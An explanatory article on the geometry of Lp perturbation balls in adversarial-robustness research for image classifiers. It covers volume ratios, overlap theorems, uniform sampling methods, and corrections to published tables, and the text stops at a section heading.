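# How far perturbation balls under different norms overlap, and when one threat model is redundant

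## What are perturbation balls, and what does it mean for two to overlap?

A perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a starting input, usually a clean image. Researchers use these balls to describe how robust an image classifier is, meaning how far someone can alter an image before the classifier mislabels it. Robustness became a pressing concern when they found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. Researchers define a small change in several ways, and each definition gives a ball of a different shape. A classifier that is robust inside one ball may not be robust inside another, so it is natural to ask how much the two overlap.

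An image can be written as a list of numbers and treated as a point in space. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions. Researchers usually rescale each value to lie between 0 and 1, so all possible images fill a box with sides of length 1. A perturbation is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each value.

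In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) call a classifier locally robust within a distance epsilon of an image if it gives every point within that distance the same class as the image. Those points form the perturbation ball, and epsilon is its radius. A distance measure and a radius together define a threat model, the set of changes the classifier should withstand.

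### How large is a change?

The usual measures of distance belong to one family, the Lp norms. The Lp norm of a perturbation raises the absolute size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root of the sum. L1 is therefore the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes, and L2 is ordinary straight-line length. As p grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, and L-infinity is the size of the largest single change. L0 counts how many values have changed and ignores by how much.

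Two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image show how much these measures can differ. One changes a single value by 0.55, and the other changes every value by 0.01.

| Measure | One value changed by 0.55 | All 3,072 values changed by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3,072 |
| L0.5 | 0.55 | about 94,372 |
| L1 | 0.55 | 30.72 |
| L2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| L-infinity | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The large L0.5 entry on the right follows from the definition. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, 3,072 of these add up to 307.2, and the square of 307.2 is about 94,372. The two perturbations have the same L2 norm, but an L-infinity ball of radius 0.03 contains the even change and excludes the concentrated one, while an L1 ball of radius 12 does the opposite.

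One therefore cannot judge a ball's size from its radius without knowing the norm. In tests on CIFAR images, Siedel and colleagues use L2 radii between 0.25 and 5 and L0.5 radii between 25,000 and 400,000.

Strictly speaking, L0 and L0.5 are not norms. Doubling a perturbation should double its size, but it leaves L0 unchanged because L0 only counts the changed values. L0.5 does double, but it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the size of two perturbations combined not exceed the sum of their separate sizes. Changing one value by 0.1 gives an L0.5 size of 0.1, but changing two values by 0.1 each gives 0.4, which exceeds the sum of 0.2.

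Measures with p between 0 and 1 are still useful. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes them as "soft" versions of L0. An L0 limit counts every altered pixel equally, however slight the change. Under a fractional measure, an attacker can still overwrite a few pixels completely, but slight changes to other pixels count less toward the limit.

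### Shapes in the plane, and why they mislead

When only two values can change, we can draw the balls. The L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L1 ball is a diamond with its points on the axes. The L0.5 ball is a four-pointed star whose sides curve inwards. An L0 ball of radius 1 contains every point where at most one value has changed, so it is a cross made of two lines.

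An L0 ball has zero volume in d dimensions unless its radius allows every value to change, just as a line has no area. Any figure for how much of an L0 ball overlaps another ball therefore depends on the rule for drawing points from the L0 ball. Siedel and colleagues set a certain proportion of the values to 0 or 1, and their L0 radius is that proportion rather than the number of values.

The drawings show the balls' shapes correctly but are misleading about how much the balls overlap in high dimensions. A square and a disc with the same centre and equal areas share about 91 per cent of their area. In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) proved that when L-infinity and L2 balls have equal volumes, the fraction of their volume that they share falls exponentially towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

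Corners account for much of this, and their effect in high dimensions can't be guessed from a picture of a diamond inside a disc inside a square. If a cube reaches 1 unit from its centre to the middle of each face, its corners are √d units from the centre, as Ball (1997) notes in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*. That distance is 1.4 units in the plane and about 55 at d = 3,072, where the cube's volume tends to lie towards the corners rather than near the middle of the faces. The L1 ball's volume tends to lie towards its faces instead. At the same d, the centres of those faces are only 0.018 units from the ball's centre, while its corners are 1 unit away.

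### The share of one ball inside another

The share of ball A inside ball B is the volume common to both, divided by the volume of A. It is also the probability that a point drawn uniformly at random from A falls inside B, and Siedel and colleagues use this to estimate the share for balls of CIFAR-10 size. The share of B inside A is the common volume divided by the volume of B, so the two shares differ whenever the volumes do. For example, a disc of radius 1 lies entirely within a square with the same centre and sides of length 4, so 100 per cent of the disc is inside the square, but only about 20 per cent of the square is inside the disc.

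In high dimensions this asymmetry becomes extreme, because a ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius. For example, an L2 ball of radius 4 contains all of the L2 ball of radius 3.9 around the same image. The smaller ball's radius is 97.5 per cent of the larger one's, so in two dimensions it fills 95 per cent of the larger ball. At d = 3,072 it fills a fraction of 0.975 to the power 3,072, which is about 10^-34.

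About 99 per cent of the volume of the ball of radius 4 lies in a thin shell between 3.994 and 4 from the centre. This follows from scaling alone, so it also holds for L0.5, L1 and L-infinity balls if we measure the distance to the surface in each ball's own norm. A point is near the surface of an L-infinity ball when at least one of its 3,072 changes is close to the limit, and the others can take any value within the limit.

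Two balls can therefore hardly ever each contain most of the other. For both shares to exceed one half, the volumes must agree to within a factor of two, and at d = 3,072 a ball doubles in volume when its radius grows by about 0.02 per cent. Outside this narrow range of radii, at least one of the shares is small. Often one ball contains nearly all of the other but is almost entirely unfilled by it. In other cases, neither ball contains a notable share of the other. If one ball stays fixed and the radius of the other varies, the radii at which this happens form the no-overlap range.

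### Which balls should one compare?

Every comparison depends on how one pairs the radii, and researchers do this in three ways.

The simplest way to choose the radii is to make them numerically equal. The ball with the smaller p then always lies inside the ball with the larger p, but equal radii make little sense for comparing threats because they can allow changes of very different sizes. An L2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of about 0.009 per value when the change is spread evenly, while an L-infinity radius of 0.5 allows every value to move by half its range, which is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey.

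Araujo and colleagues instead choose radii that give the two balls the same volume, to compare attacks of similar strength. For CIFAR-10, these radii are 0.03 for L-infinity and 0.8 for L2.

The third option is to use the standard benchmark radii. For CIFAR-10, these are usually 8/255 (about 0.031) for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, and *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) gives 12 as the common choice for L1. Researchers have linked the L-infinity radius to the point at which people begin to notice a change, though Siedel and colleagues caution that an exact threshold is hard to justify.

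One convention pairs an L-infinity ball with an L2 ball of radius 0.8, while another pairs nearly the same L-infinity ball with an L2 ball of radius 0.5. At d = 3,072, the smaller L2 ball has about 10^-627 times the volume of the larger one.

### Random and adversarial perturbations

Shares of volume describe where random points fall. A random perturbation is drawn at random from a ball, without consulting the classifier. An adversarial perturbation comes from an attack, which is a search for a change that makes the classifier err. In adversarial training, developers run such an attack throughout training and teach the classifier to label the perturbed inputs correctly.

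*Robustness of classifiers to uniform l_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares two distances for a given image. The first is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, which is the distance to the classifier's decision boundary. The second is the radius at which noise drawn uniformly from an Lp ball changes the class with some small fixed probability. For a linear classifier (one that decides by a weighted sum of the d input values) whose weights point in a random direction, the noise radius is larger by a factor on the order of the square root of d for every p above 1, and by rather more for p = 1. At d = 3,072, the square root is about 55.

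The reason is easiest to see in L2. A random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction that leads straight to the boundary, so only about 1/55 of a random step moves towards it. Franceschi and colleagues extend the result to classifiers whose boundary is roughly flat near the image, which they take to be true of modern networks. But if a classifier looks at only one input value, the gap under L-infinity disappears, because the problem effectively has one dimension.

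A region can take up a negligible share of a ball's volume and still contain every error that matters. Suppose a flat decision boundary passes an image at an L2 distance of 1, and consider the L2 ball of radius 4 around that image. An attack can succeed with a perturbation a quarter of the maximum allowed length. Yet by a bound in Ball's lectures, the part of the ball beyond the boundary makes up less than 10^-41 of its volume, so no feasible number of random draws from the ball would land there.

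### Three senses of "redundant"

A threat model is redundant if it adds little once another is covered, but "adds little" can have several meanings. One is based on volume, where threat model A is redundant given B if nearly all of ball A lies inside ball B. Siedel and colleagues use this meaning when they conclude that random corruptions under many different norms are largely redundant, since most of them fall in the same region of the input space.

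Threat model A is redundant by measured robustness if, in tests, a classifier trained to withstand B does about as well against A as one trained for A itself. The tests can use random noise or attacks, and the result applies only to the classifiers, radii and attacks tested.

Redundancy by proof relies on certificates. As Levine and Feizi describe it, a certificate comes with a prediction and gives a radius around the input within which the predicted class cannot change. If A lies entirely inside B, a certificate for B also holds for A. If only 99.99 per cent of A lies inside B, the certificate may not hold for A, because an error could lie in the remaining 0.01 per cent. Even when B contains all of A, the inherited certificate can be weak. Levine and Feizi, for example, built their certificates directly for fractional p, and present them as a real gain over converting existing L1 certificates.

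If A lies entirely inside B, every adversarial perturbation in A is also in B, so a model that withstands all attacks in B also withstands all attacks in A. Good results on random noise from B make good results on noise from A plausible but do not guarantee them, because if A fills only 10^-34 of B's volume, random draws from B practically never land in A.

In practice, two balls can overlap in one sense but not in another. In the experiments of *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019), most of the L1 ball's volume lay inside the L-infinity ball, but L1 attacks found very different adversarial examples from L-infinity attacks. The paper also tested classifiers trained for provable L-infinity robustness. On some datasets, attacks within the L2 ball failed on many images, but the proofs could rule out an L2 error for fewer than 1% of images.

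## How do the balls compare at equal radius and at equal volume?

At equal radius, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, and the L2 ball lies inside the L-infinity ball, in any number of dimensions. To see why, square the L1 norm of a perturbation. The result is the sum of the squared changes plus twice the product of every pair of absolute changes. Those products are never negative, so the squared L1 norm is at least the sum of squares, which is the squared L2 norm. The sum of squares is in turn at least as large as its largest term, which is the squared L-infinity norm. For every perturbation, then:

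L-infinity norm ≤ L2 norm ≤ L1 norm

A perturbation whose L1 norm is within the radius therefore has L2 and L-infinity norms within it too.

A similar argument works for any two measures Lp and Lq with p below q, including L0.5. If we scale the perturbation so that its Lp size is 1, no single change can exceed 1. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power never makes it larger, so the sum of the q-th powers is at most 1, and so is the Lq size.

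A perturbation that changes a single value by the whole radius has the same size under all these measures, so the nested balls of equal radius touch at 2d points (6,144 for CIFAR-10). If the inner ball grows by any amount, it extends outside the outer ball at those points.

### The volumes at equal radius

An L-infinity ball of radius r is a cube with sides of length 2r, so its volume is (2r)^d. The L1 ball consists of 2^d identical pieces, one for each combination of plus and minus signs, and each piece has volume r^d / d!, where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d. The volume of the L2 ball is π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1). The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, and for even d the term Γ(d/2 + 1) is simply (d/2)!. One formula covers every p above 0:

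volume = (2r)^d × Γ(1 + 1/p)^d / Γ(1 + d/p)

When two balls have the same radius, r^d cancels and the ratio of their volumes depends only on the dimension.

| d | L-infinity to L2 | L2 to L1 | L-infinity to L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 6 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 19.7 | 120 |
| 10 | 401.5 | 9,037 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 4.1 × 10^7 | 6.0 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 3,072 | about 10^4390 | about 10^4991 | about 10^9381 |

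At equal radius, the smaller ball lies wholly inside the larger one, so these ratios also give the share of the larger ball that the smaller one fills. The L2 ball fills 1 part in 401.5 of the L-infinity ball at d = 10, or about 0.25%, and 1 part in 10^4390 at d = 3,072. At d = 3,072, the L1 ball has about 10^10304 times the volume of the L0.5 ball of the same radius.

*Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Vock and Morozov, 2023), an early preprint, lists the first two of these ratios for d up to 20. Its row for d = 3 agrees with the formula, but the two columns are swapped from d = 5 on. The table gives 19.7, 9,037 and 6 × 10^10 as the ratios of L-infinity to L2, and 6.1, 401.5 and 4 × 10^7 as the ratios of L2 to L1. The camera-ready version moves the table to an appendix with the numbers unchanged.

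The mistake doesn't affect their overlap estimates, which come from random sampling and don't use the table. But a reader of the printed columns would conclude that L-infinity and L2 balls differ more in volume than L2 and L1 balls do, whereas the gap between L2 and L1 is larger in every row of the corrected table.

### When neither ball contains the other

The ball with the smaller p needs a much larger radius to contain the other ball. The corners of an L-infinity ball of radius r have an L2 norm of √d × r, so an L2 ball must have at least that radius to contain them. For any p below q, the Lp norm of a perturbation is at most d^(1/p − 1/q) times its Lq norm. A perturbation reaches this bound when all its coordinates have the same absolute value, as they do at the corners of the L-infinity ball.

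For p < q, the two inequalities determine when one ball contains the other. The Lp ball lies inside the Lq ball if its radius is no larger than the Lq radius, and it contains the Lq ball if its radius is at least d^(1/p − 1/q) times the Lq radius. Between those two values, neither ball contains the other. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) considers only this middle range, because outside it a guarantee for the larger ball already covers the smaller one.

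In image-sized dimensions, neither ball contains the other over a wide range of radii. At d = 3,072, the factor d^(1/p − 1/q) is about 55 for L1 against L2 and for L2 against L-infinity, 3,072 for L1 against L-infinity, and about 170,000 for L0.5 against L2. The limits below hold the L2 ball fixed at radius 4.

| Other ball | Lies inside the L2 ball at radii | Contains the L2 ball at radii |
|---|---|---|
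| L0.5 | up to 4 | from about 681,000 |
| L1 | up to 4 | from about 222 |
| L-infinity | up to about 0.072 | from 4 |

These limits apply to the full balls, including points that are not valid images. Since image values run from 0 to 1, no value can change by more than 1, so an L-infinity ball of radius 1 contains every valid image.

Counting only valid images also gives a rule for L0, which the inequalities do not cover. If k values change by at most 1 each, the L2 norm of the change is at most √k, so an L0 ball that allows 16 changed values lies inside the L2 ball of radius 4. An L0 ball can contain an L2 ball only if it allows every value to change, because nearly all points of the L2 ball differ from the clean image in every value.

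The L1 ball of radius 100 does not lie entirely inside the L2 ball of radius 4, because its corners are at an L2 distance of 100 from the clean image. Almost all of its volume does lie inside, because a random point in the L1 ball has an L2 norm of only about 2.6. The L1 threat model is therefore redundant by volume given the L2 one, but a proof of robustness over the L2 ball would not cover the L1 ball's corners.

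### Equal volume and the theorem of Araujo and colleagues

At equal radius, the ball with the larger p has far more volume, so one can match their volumes to compare only their shapes. At d = 3,072, the L-infinity ball has about 10^4390 times the volume of the L2 ball of the same radius. The 3,072nd root of that number is about 26.9, so an L2 ball needs about 26.9 times the radius of an L-infinity ball to match its volume. Neither ball then contains the other, because that factor falls between 1 and 55.

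Araujo and colleagues proved that the overlap between balls of equal volume vanishes as the dimension d grows. Because the volumes are equal, the overlap is the same share of each ball, so one calculation is enough.

The proof sets the L-infinity radius to 1. To draw a random point from that ball, one draws each of the d changes independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The point also lies in the L2 ball if the sum of the squared changes is at most R², where R is the L2 radius that gives equal volume:

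R = (2/√π) × Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d)

For large d, R² is close to 2d/(πe), or about 0.234d. The square of a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 averages 1/3, so the squared coordinates of a random point in the cube should sum to about 0.333d. Such a point therefore typically lies outside the L2 ball. The remaining step is to bound the probability that the sum is 0.234d or less.

For this step Araujo and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded numbers can stray from its expected value. When d such numbers each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their sum falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/d). Here t is about (0.333 − 0.234)d, or 0.099d. The exponent therefore grows in proportion to d, and the share shrinks exponentially. The published proof leaves out the factor of 2, which makes the bound weaker but keeps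 it valid:

share ≤ exp(−(2/(πe) − 1/3)² d), apart from terms that matter less as d grows

The inequality applies only from d = 10 on, where R² is smaller than the expected sum of squares. In the plane, R² is 1.27 and the expected sum is only 0.67, so a typical point of the square lies inside the disc.

At d = 3,072, the sum has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 16.5, and R² is about 722. A point lands in the L2 ball only if its sum is at least 18 standard deviations below the mean.

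For CIFAR-10, Araujo and colleagues use radii of 0.03 for L-infinity and 0.8 for L2. A random point from the L-infinity ball has an L2 norm of about 0.96, rarely differing from that by more than 0.02, so it lies well outside the L2 ball. Most coordinates of a random point from the L2 ball are well below 0.03 in absolute value, but about 120 of the 3,072 typically exceed it, and one is enough to put the point outside the L-infinity ball.

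The published radii are rounded, so the two balls have only roughly equal volume. An L2 ball needs a radius of 0.806 to match the volume of the L-infinity ball of radius 0.03. With a radius of 0.8, it has only about one six-billionth of that volume, because in so many dimensions a small change in radius changes the volume greatly. The overlap is negligible with either L2 radius, so the conclusion stands.

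### The printed bounds are too small

Araujo and colleagues also calculated their bound for the dimensions of three standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (large photographs), but their printed values do not follow from their formula. At d = 3,072 their table lists 10^-578, whereas the exponent in the proof gives about 10^-13 and the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality, with the factor of 2, gives about 10^-26.

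Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the squared changes, so it can greatly overstate a probability this small. A large-deviation estimate uses their whole distribution and comes much closer to the true share. It tilts the distribution towards small changes until the required sum is typical, then calculates the share from how much the tilted distribution differs from the original. For CIFAR this gives a share of about 10^-81.

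| Collection | d | Printed bound | Bound from the printed exponent | Large-deviation estimate of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10^-144 | 10^-3 | 10^-21 |
| CIFAR | 3,072 | 10^-578 | 10^-13 | 10^-81 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 10^-28946 | 10^-642 | 10^-3957 |

The printed numbers cannot be upper bounds, since the actual shares are far larger. Two errors together reproduce every entry in the table, including 0.98 for d = 2: using R instead of R² in the exponent, and taking the average square to be 2/3 instead of 1/3. An earlier preprint, *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2019), partly supports this explanation. It has the same table but prints 2/3 in the exponent of the proof. With R² instead of R, that exponent would still give only about 10^-249 for CIFAR.

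None of this affects the theorem, because the limit depends only on 2/(πe) being smaller than 1/3. A share of 10^-81 is also practically zero.

Volume is a less secure basis for conclusions about defences. Araujo and colleagues argue that a defence covering the whole L-infinity ball is unlikely to help against L2 attacks. They say this would follow if adversarial examples were spread uniformly through the ball. Attacks do not choose their points uniformly, so they use experiments to support the claim.

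### How much depends on the pairing

Araujo and colleagues note that their theorem extends easily to other pairs of norms. L1 and L2 are a useful test because their shapes are closer to each other. At d = 3,072, the L1 radius must be about 42 times the L2 radius for the volumes to match. A random point in the L1 ball then has an L2 norm about 7.5 per cent greater than the L2 radius, with a typical variation of under 1 per cent. Fewer than one point in a billion lands inside the L2 ball, so even these two balls are almost disjoint by volume.

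Two balls overlap most easily when a large one contains a small one, which equal volume rules out. Balls of equal volume can have a large share in common only if they nearly coincide, and balls of different shapes do not nearly coincide in thousands of dimensions.

Small changes of radius can therefore reverse the result. With the L-infinity radius fixed at 0.03, an L2 ball of equal radius lies entirely inside the L-infinity ball. At an L2 radius of 0.806, the volumes are equal, and the balls share about one part in 10^81 of their volume. At 1.0, the L2 ball contains practically all of the L-infinity ball, because random points in the L-infinity ball have L2 norms close to 0.96. The L2 ball then has about 10^288 times the volume of the L-infinity ball.

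The L-infinity radius guaranteed by an L2 certificate changes far less over the same range. An L2 certificate of radius 0.806 guarantees an L-infinity radius of about 0.0145, and one of radius 1.0 guarantees about 0.018. The L2 ball of radius 1.0 contains practically all of the volume of the L-infinity ball of radius 0.03, but its certificate guarantees only about three-fifths of that L-infinity radius.

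## How was the overlap measured for image-sized inputs, and what was found?

Siedel and colleagues estimated how much of one ball's volume lies inside another by drawing random points from the first ball and counting how many also lay in the second. They used sampling because no simple formula gives the volume shared by balls of two different norms at d = 3,072. Checking each point only requires computing its size in the second ball's norm.

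The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions. For a true share s and n points, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is at most 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 points. The hard part is drawing points uniformly from a ball.

### Why drawing from a cube fails

The obvious way to sample points uniformly from a ball is to draw them from an enclosing cube and discard those outside the ball. This works well in two dimensions. Extreme Learning's tutorial *How to generate uniformly random points on n-spheres and in n-balls* gives the proportion kept for a disc as about 0.78, but warns that the method can become extremely inefficient in higher dimensions.

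The proportion of draws kept is the volume of the ball divided by the volume of the cube (Stefanescu and Craiu, 1987, *Generating Uniformly Distributed Points in a Sphere of Norm ||·||_p in R^n*). An L-infinity ball is a cube, so the volume ratios at equal radius give this proportion directly. At d = 3,072, it would take about 10^4390 draws from the cube to get one point in the L2 ball, and about 10^19685 to get one in the L0.5 ball.

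### Drawing points from the ball directly

Siedel and colleagues instead use a method from Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo (1998), in *Uniform Sample Generation in l_p Balls for Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, who wanted to test control systems under bounded uncertainty. It wastes no draws and works for any p above 0 short of infinity. To draw one point from an Lp ball:

1. Draw d independent numbers from a gamma distribution with shape 1/p and scale 1, and raise each to the power 1/p. (Gamma distributions are a family of distributions over positive numbers.)
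2. Give each number a plus or minus sign at random.
3. Compute the Lp size of the resulting list and divide every number by it, so that the list has size 1.
4. Draw w uniformly between 0 and 1, and multiply the list by w^(1/d) and by the radius.
5. Add the result to the clean image.

The first two steps produce values x whose probability density is proportional to exp(−|x|^p). The values are independent, so the density of the whole list is proportional to exp(−(|x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p)). This depends only on the list's Lp size, so all points of the same Lp size are equally likely. For p = 2, the values follow a normal distribution, and the density is the same in every direction.

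The fourth step sets the distance from the centre using the factor w^(1/d). This factor is at most r with probability r^d, which is the fraction of the volume of the ball of radius 1 that lies within radius r. At d = 3,072 the factor is nearly always close to 1, with a median of 0.9998.

Here is the calculation for an image with three values and a ball of radius 1, once for L2 and once for L0.5. In both cases w is 0.512, whose cube root is 0.8.

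| Step | L2 ball | L0.5 ball |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma draws | 0.04, 0.36, 0.81 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Raised to the power 1/p | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 1, 4, 9 |
| With random signs | 0.2, −0.6, 0.9 | 1, −4, 9 |
| Size of the list | 1.1 | 36 |
| Divided by that size | 0.182, −0.545, 0.818 | 0.028, −0.111, 0.250 |
| Multiplied by 0.8 | 0.145, −0.436, 0.655 | 0.022, −0.089, 0.200 |

The L2 point also lies in an L1 ball if its absolute changes sum to no more than that ball's radius. They sum to 1.24, so the point is outside an L1 ball of radius 1 and inside one of radius 1.5. Repeating this check for 1,000 points gives the estimated share. L-infinity needs no such method because its changes are independent of one another.

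Stefanescu and Craiu had already proved a close variant in 1987. It uses the same gamma draws and signs but replaces the fourth step. Before taking the p-th root to get the list's size, it adds an exponential random number, −ln U, with U uniform between 0 and 1. This makes the divisor slightly too large, which pulls the point inside the ball by the right amount. SecML-Torch, a library for testing the security of machine-learning models, also adds an exponential draw in its *Source code for secmlt.data.lp_uniform_sampling*.

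Skipping the fourth step puts every point on the surface of the ball, but generally not uniformly. *Uniform Distributions on p-Balls and the Singular Role of p=1,2,∞* (2024) disputes the common claim that dividing by the norm samples the surface uniformly, which it says is true only when p is 1, 2 or infinity. Siedel and colleagues make that claim for their own algorithm, but their overlap estimates are unaffected because they use points from inside the balls.

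### The experiment with 1,000 points

Siedel and colleagues had found that training on one kind of random noise helped against most other kinds. In the appendix to their 2024 computer vision conference paper, they measured overlap to find out whether the noises occupy the same region of the input space. They fixed an L2 ball of radius 4 in 3,072 dimensions and compared it with L0, L0.5, L1, L10, L50 and L-infinity balls of varying radius, drawing 1,000 points from each ball at each setting. Each of their six plots shows two curves, the share of the other ball that lies inside the L2 ball and the share of the L2 ball that lies inside the other.

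For L1, they found that one ball contains most of the other at most radii. For L0, there is a large range of radii at which the points from each ball fall outside the other. They report the same "in a weaker form" for L0.5 and L-infinity, and describe L50 as somewhat distinct from L2, much like L-infinity.

They give no table of values, but one can calculate the radii at which the curves should drop. In so many dimensions, nearly all random points from a given ball have about the same L2 norm, so each share falls from almost 100% to almost 0% within a fairly narrow band of radii. The table here lists the calculated radii at which each share passes one half.

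| Other ball | Mostly inside the L2 ball up to radius | Contains most of the L2 ball from radius | Second radius divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | about 250,000 | about 460,000 | 1.9 |
| L1 | 157 | 177 | 1.1 |
| L10 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| L50 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| L-infinity | 0.125 | 0.27 | 2.1 |

The no-overlap range lies between the two radii. The ratio in the last column measures its width better than the plots do, because either gap would look smaller if the horizontal axis extended beyond its current limit of 200 for L1 or 0.5 for L-infinity. The ratio also does not depend on setting the L2 radius to 4, since doubling that radius would double every other radius in the table.

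Siedel and colleagues conclude from these plots and their training results that random Lp noises with p above 0 are largely redundant, especially at arbitrarily chosen radii, and that the choice among them makes little difference for training and testing.

The calculated radii support part of this. Nearly all of the L-infinity radii in the paper's CIFAR tests, which run from 0.005 to 0.15, are below 0.125, where the L2 ball of radius 4 contains most of the L-infinity ball. Most of the ranges tested for L0.5, L1, L10 and L50 are also below the corresponding limits. But an L2 radius of 4 is near the top of the paper's L2 range, which starts at 0.25. Against an L2 ball of radius 0.5, every limit is one-eighth as large. An L1 ball of radius 100 is mostly inside the L2 ball of radius 4, but it contains most of the L2 ball of radius 0.5.

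### Nested balls can still occupy different regions

Nearly all of the L1 ball of radius 100 lies inside the L2 ball of radius 4, but the L1 ball fills only about 10^-697 of the L2 ball's volume. In the experiment, all 1,000 points from the L1 ball would land in the L2 ball, and none of the 1,000 points from the L2 ball would land in the L1 ball. If a classifier were trained on random points from the L2 ball, its training data would therefore almost certainly include no points from the L1 ball.

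The experiment also compares every ball only with L2 balls. This matters for a claim about many noises at once, because two balls can both lie inside a third and barely overlap each other. For example, random points from the L1 ball of radius 100 and the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 have L2 norms of about 2.6 and 3.2, so the L2 ball of radius 4 contains nearly all of both. But a random point from the L-infinity ball has an L1 norm of about 154, which puts it outside the L1 ball. A random point from the L1 ball typically changes about 140 values by more than 0.1, and one such change is enough to put it outside the L-infinity ball.

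The finding that most balls nest with an L2 ball does not establish that those balls overlap with each other. Testing that would mean running the same experiment for each pair of norms, which takes little compute because a thousand points at this size are only about three million numbers.

### Small shares look like zero

With 1,000 points, the smallest nonzero share the experiment can register is 0.1 per cent. If the true share were 0.1 per cent, about 37 per cent of such experiments would still produce no hits. A count of zero therefore shows only that the share is below about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Likewise, if all 1,000 points land in the other ball, up to about 0.3 per cent of the volume could still be outside it.

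The sampling experiment is too coarse to check the theorem of Araujo and colleagues on balls of equal volume. The L-infinity ball with the same volume as the L2 ball of radius 4 has a radius of about 0.149, which is within the no-overlap range. The experiment would give zero for both shares there, which agrees with the theorem. But the actual share is about 10^-81, and the experiment would also give zero if the share were one in 10,000.

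That difference could matter for random noise. Siedel and colleagues train for 150 passes through the data and draw one noise pattern for every eight images, which comes to about 940,000 patterns on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If the true share were 0.05 per cent, the overlap experiment would register no hits about three times in five, yet training would include about 470 patterns from the shared region, compared with none if the share were 10^-81.

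### The special case of L0

Siedel and colleagues conclude that random L0 noise almost never falls inside an L2 ball, and that random L2 noise almost never falls inside an L0 ball. Both results depend on their definition of L0 noise, which sets the chosen values to 0 or 1. How much a value changes depends on what it was before, so the overlap depends on the image.

If the noise is equally likely to set each chosen value to 0 or 1, its L2 norm depends on the image. In a uniformly mid-grey image, every chosen value changes by 0.5, so the noise reaches an L2 norm of 4 when it affects 64 values, or 2.1 per cent of the total. In an entirely black image, about half of the chosen values stay at 0 and the rest change to 1, so the noise typically reaches the same norm at 32 chosen values, or 1.0 per cent.

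Below these proportions, L0 noise lies mostly inside the L2 ball. The weakest L0 noise in the paper's tests affects 0.5 per cent of the values, or 15 values. Up to 16 can change without leaving the L2 ball, so this noise always lies inside it. "Almost never" fairly describes the plot, whose axis runs from 0 to 100 per cent, but not the weakest noise tested.

The other curve could hardly be anything but zero, whatever the radius of the L2 ball, because L0 balls have no volume.

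There is also no single agreed way to draw L0 noise. In SecML-Torch's code, the L0 option takes the sign of a random number between 0 and 1. That sign is practically always positive, so the option returns the same change each time, +1 for every value.

### Exact volumes for L0

A later comparison avoids both the sampling and the dependence on the image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) calculate the volume of the convex hull of an L0 ball in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of l_0 Attacks*. The hull is the smallest set without dents or holes that contains the ball. Unlike the ball, it has nonzero volume, because it includes mixtures of L0 perturbations that change every value a little.

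An attacker may change t of an image's k values. The size of each change is measured as a fraction of the distance from the original value to the limit in that direction, so a change all the way to black or white counts as 1. The convex hull of the images the attacker can produce consists of all valid images whose fractions sum to at most t. Dropping the requirement that the image be valid gives a larger shape, a stretched version of the L1 ball.

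The stretched L1 ball has t^k/k! times the volume of the box of valid images. The fraction of the box that the hull fills equals the probability that k random numbers between 0 and 1 sum to at most t. Neither volume depends on the original image.

The stretched L1 ball and the hull soon become almost equal in volume as k grows. With t = 2 and k = 20, the stretched L1 ball is about 0.002 per cent larger than the hull, while the hull fills less than a trillionth of the box. If 1,000 points were sampled from the stretched L1 ball, all of them would almost certainly lie in the hull.

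Although the hull and the stretched L1 ball have nearly the same volume, they give different guarantees. To prove that a classifier is robust, verification programs calculate how far a weighted sum of the input values can rise or fall within the allowed set. Suppose fully changing each of three values could raise the sum by 5, 3 and 1 respectively, and the attacker may change two of them. Over the hull, the largest possible rise is 5 + 3 = 8, which is also the exact answer for the L0 ball. Over the stretched L1 ball it is 2 × 5 = 10, because the attacker can put all of the allowed change into the most sensitive value and push it beyond the valid range. A proof that needs the rise to stay below 9 therefore succeeds with the hull but fails with the stretched L1 ball.

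## Why does the overlap jump from almost nothing to almost everything?

Each share jumps because nearly all random points in one ball have about the same size in the other ball's norm, so they fall on the same side of its surface. Their size varies little because an Lq norm with finite q adds up 3,072 nearly independent terms, whose random variations largely cancel out.

### A random point has an almost fixed norm

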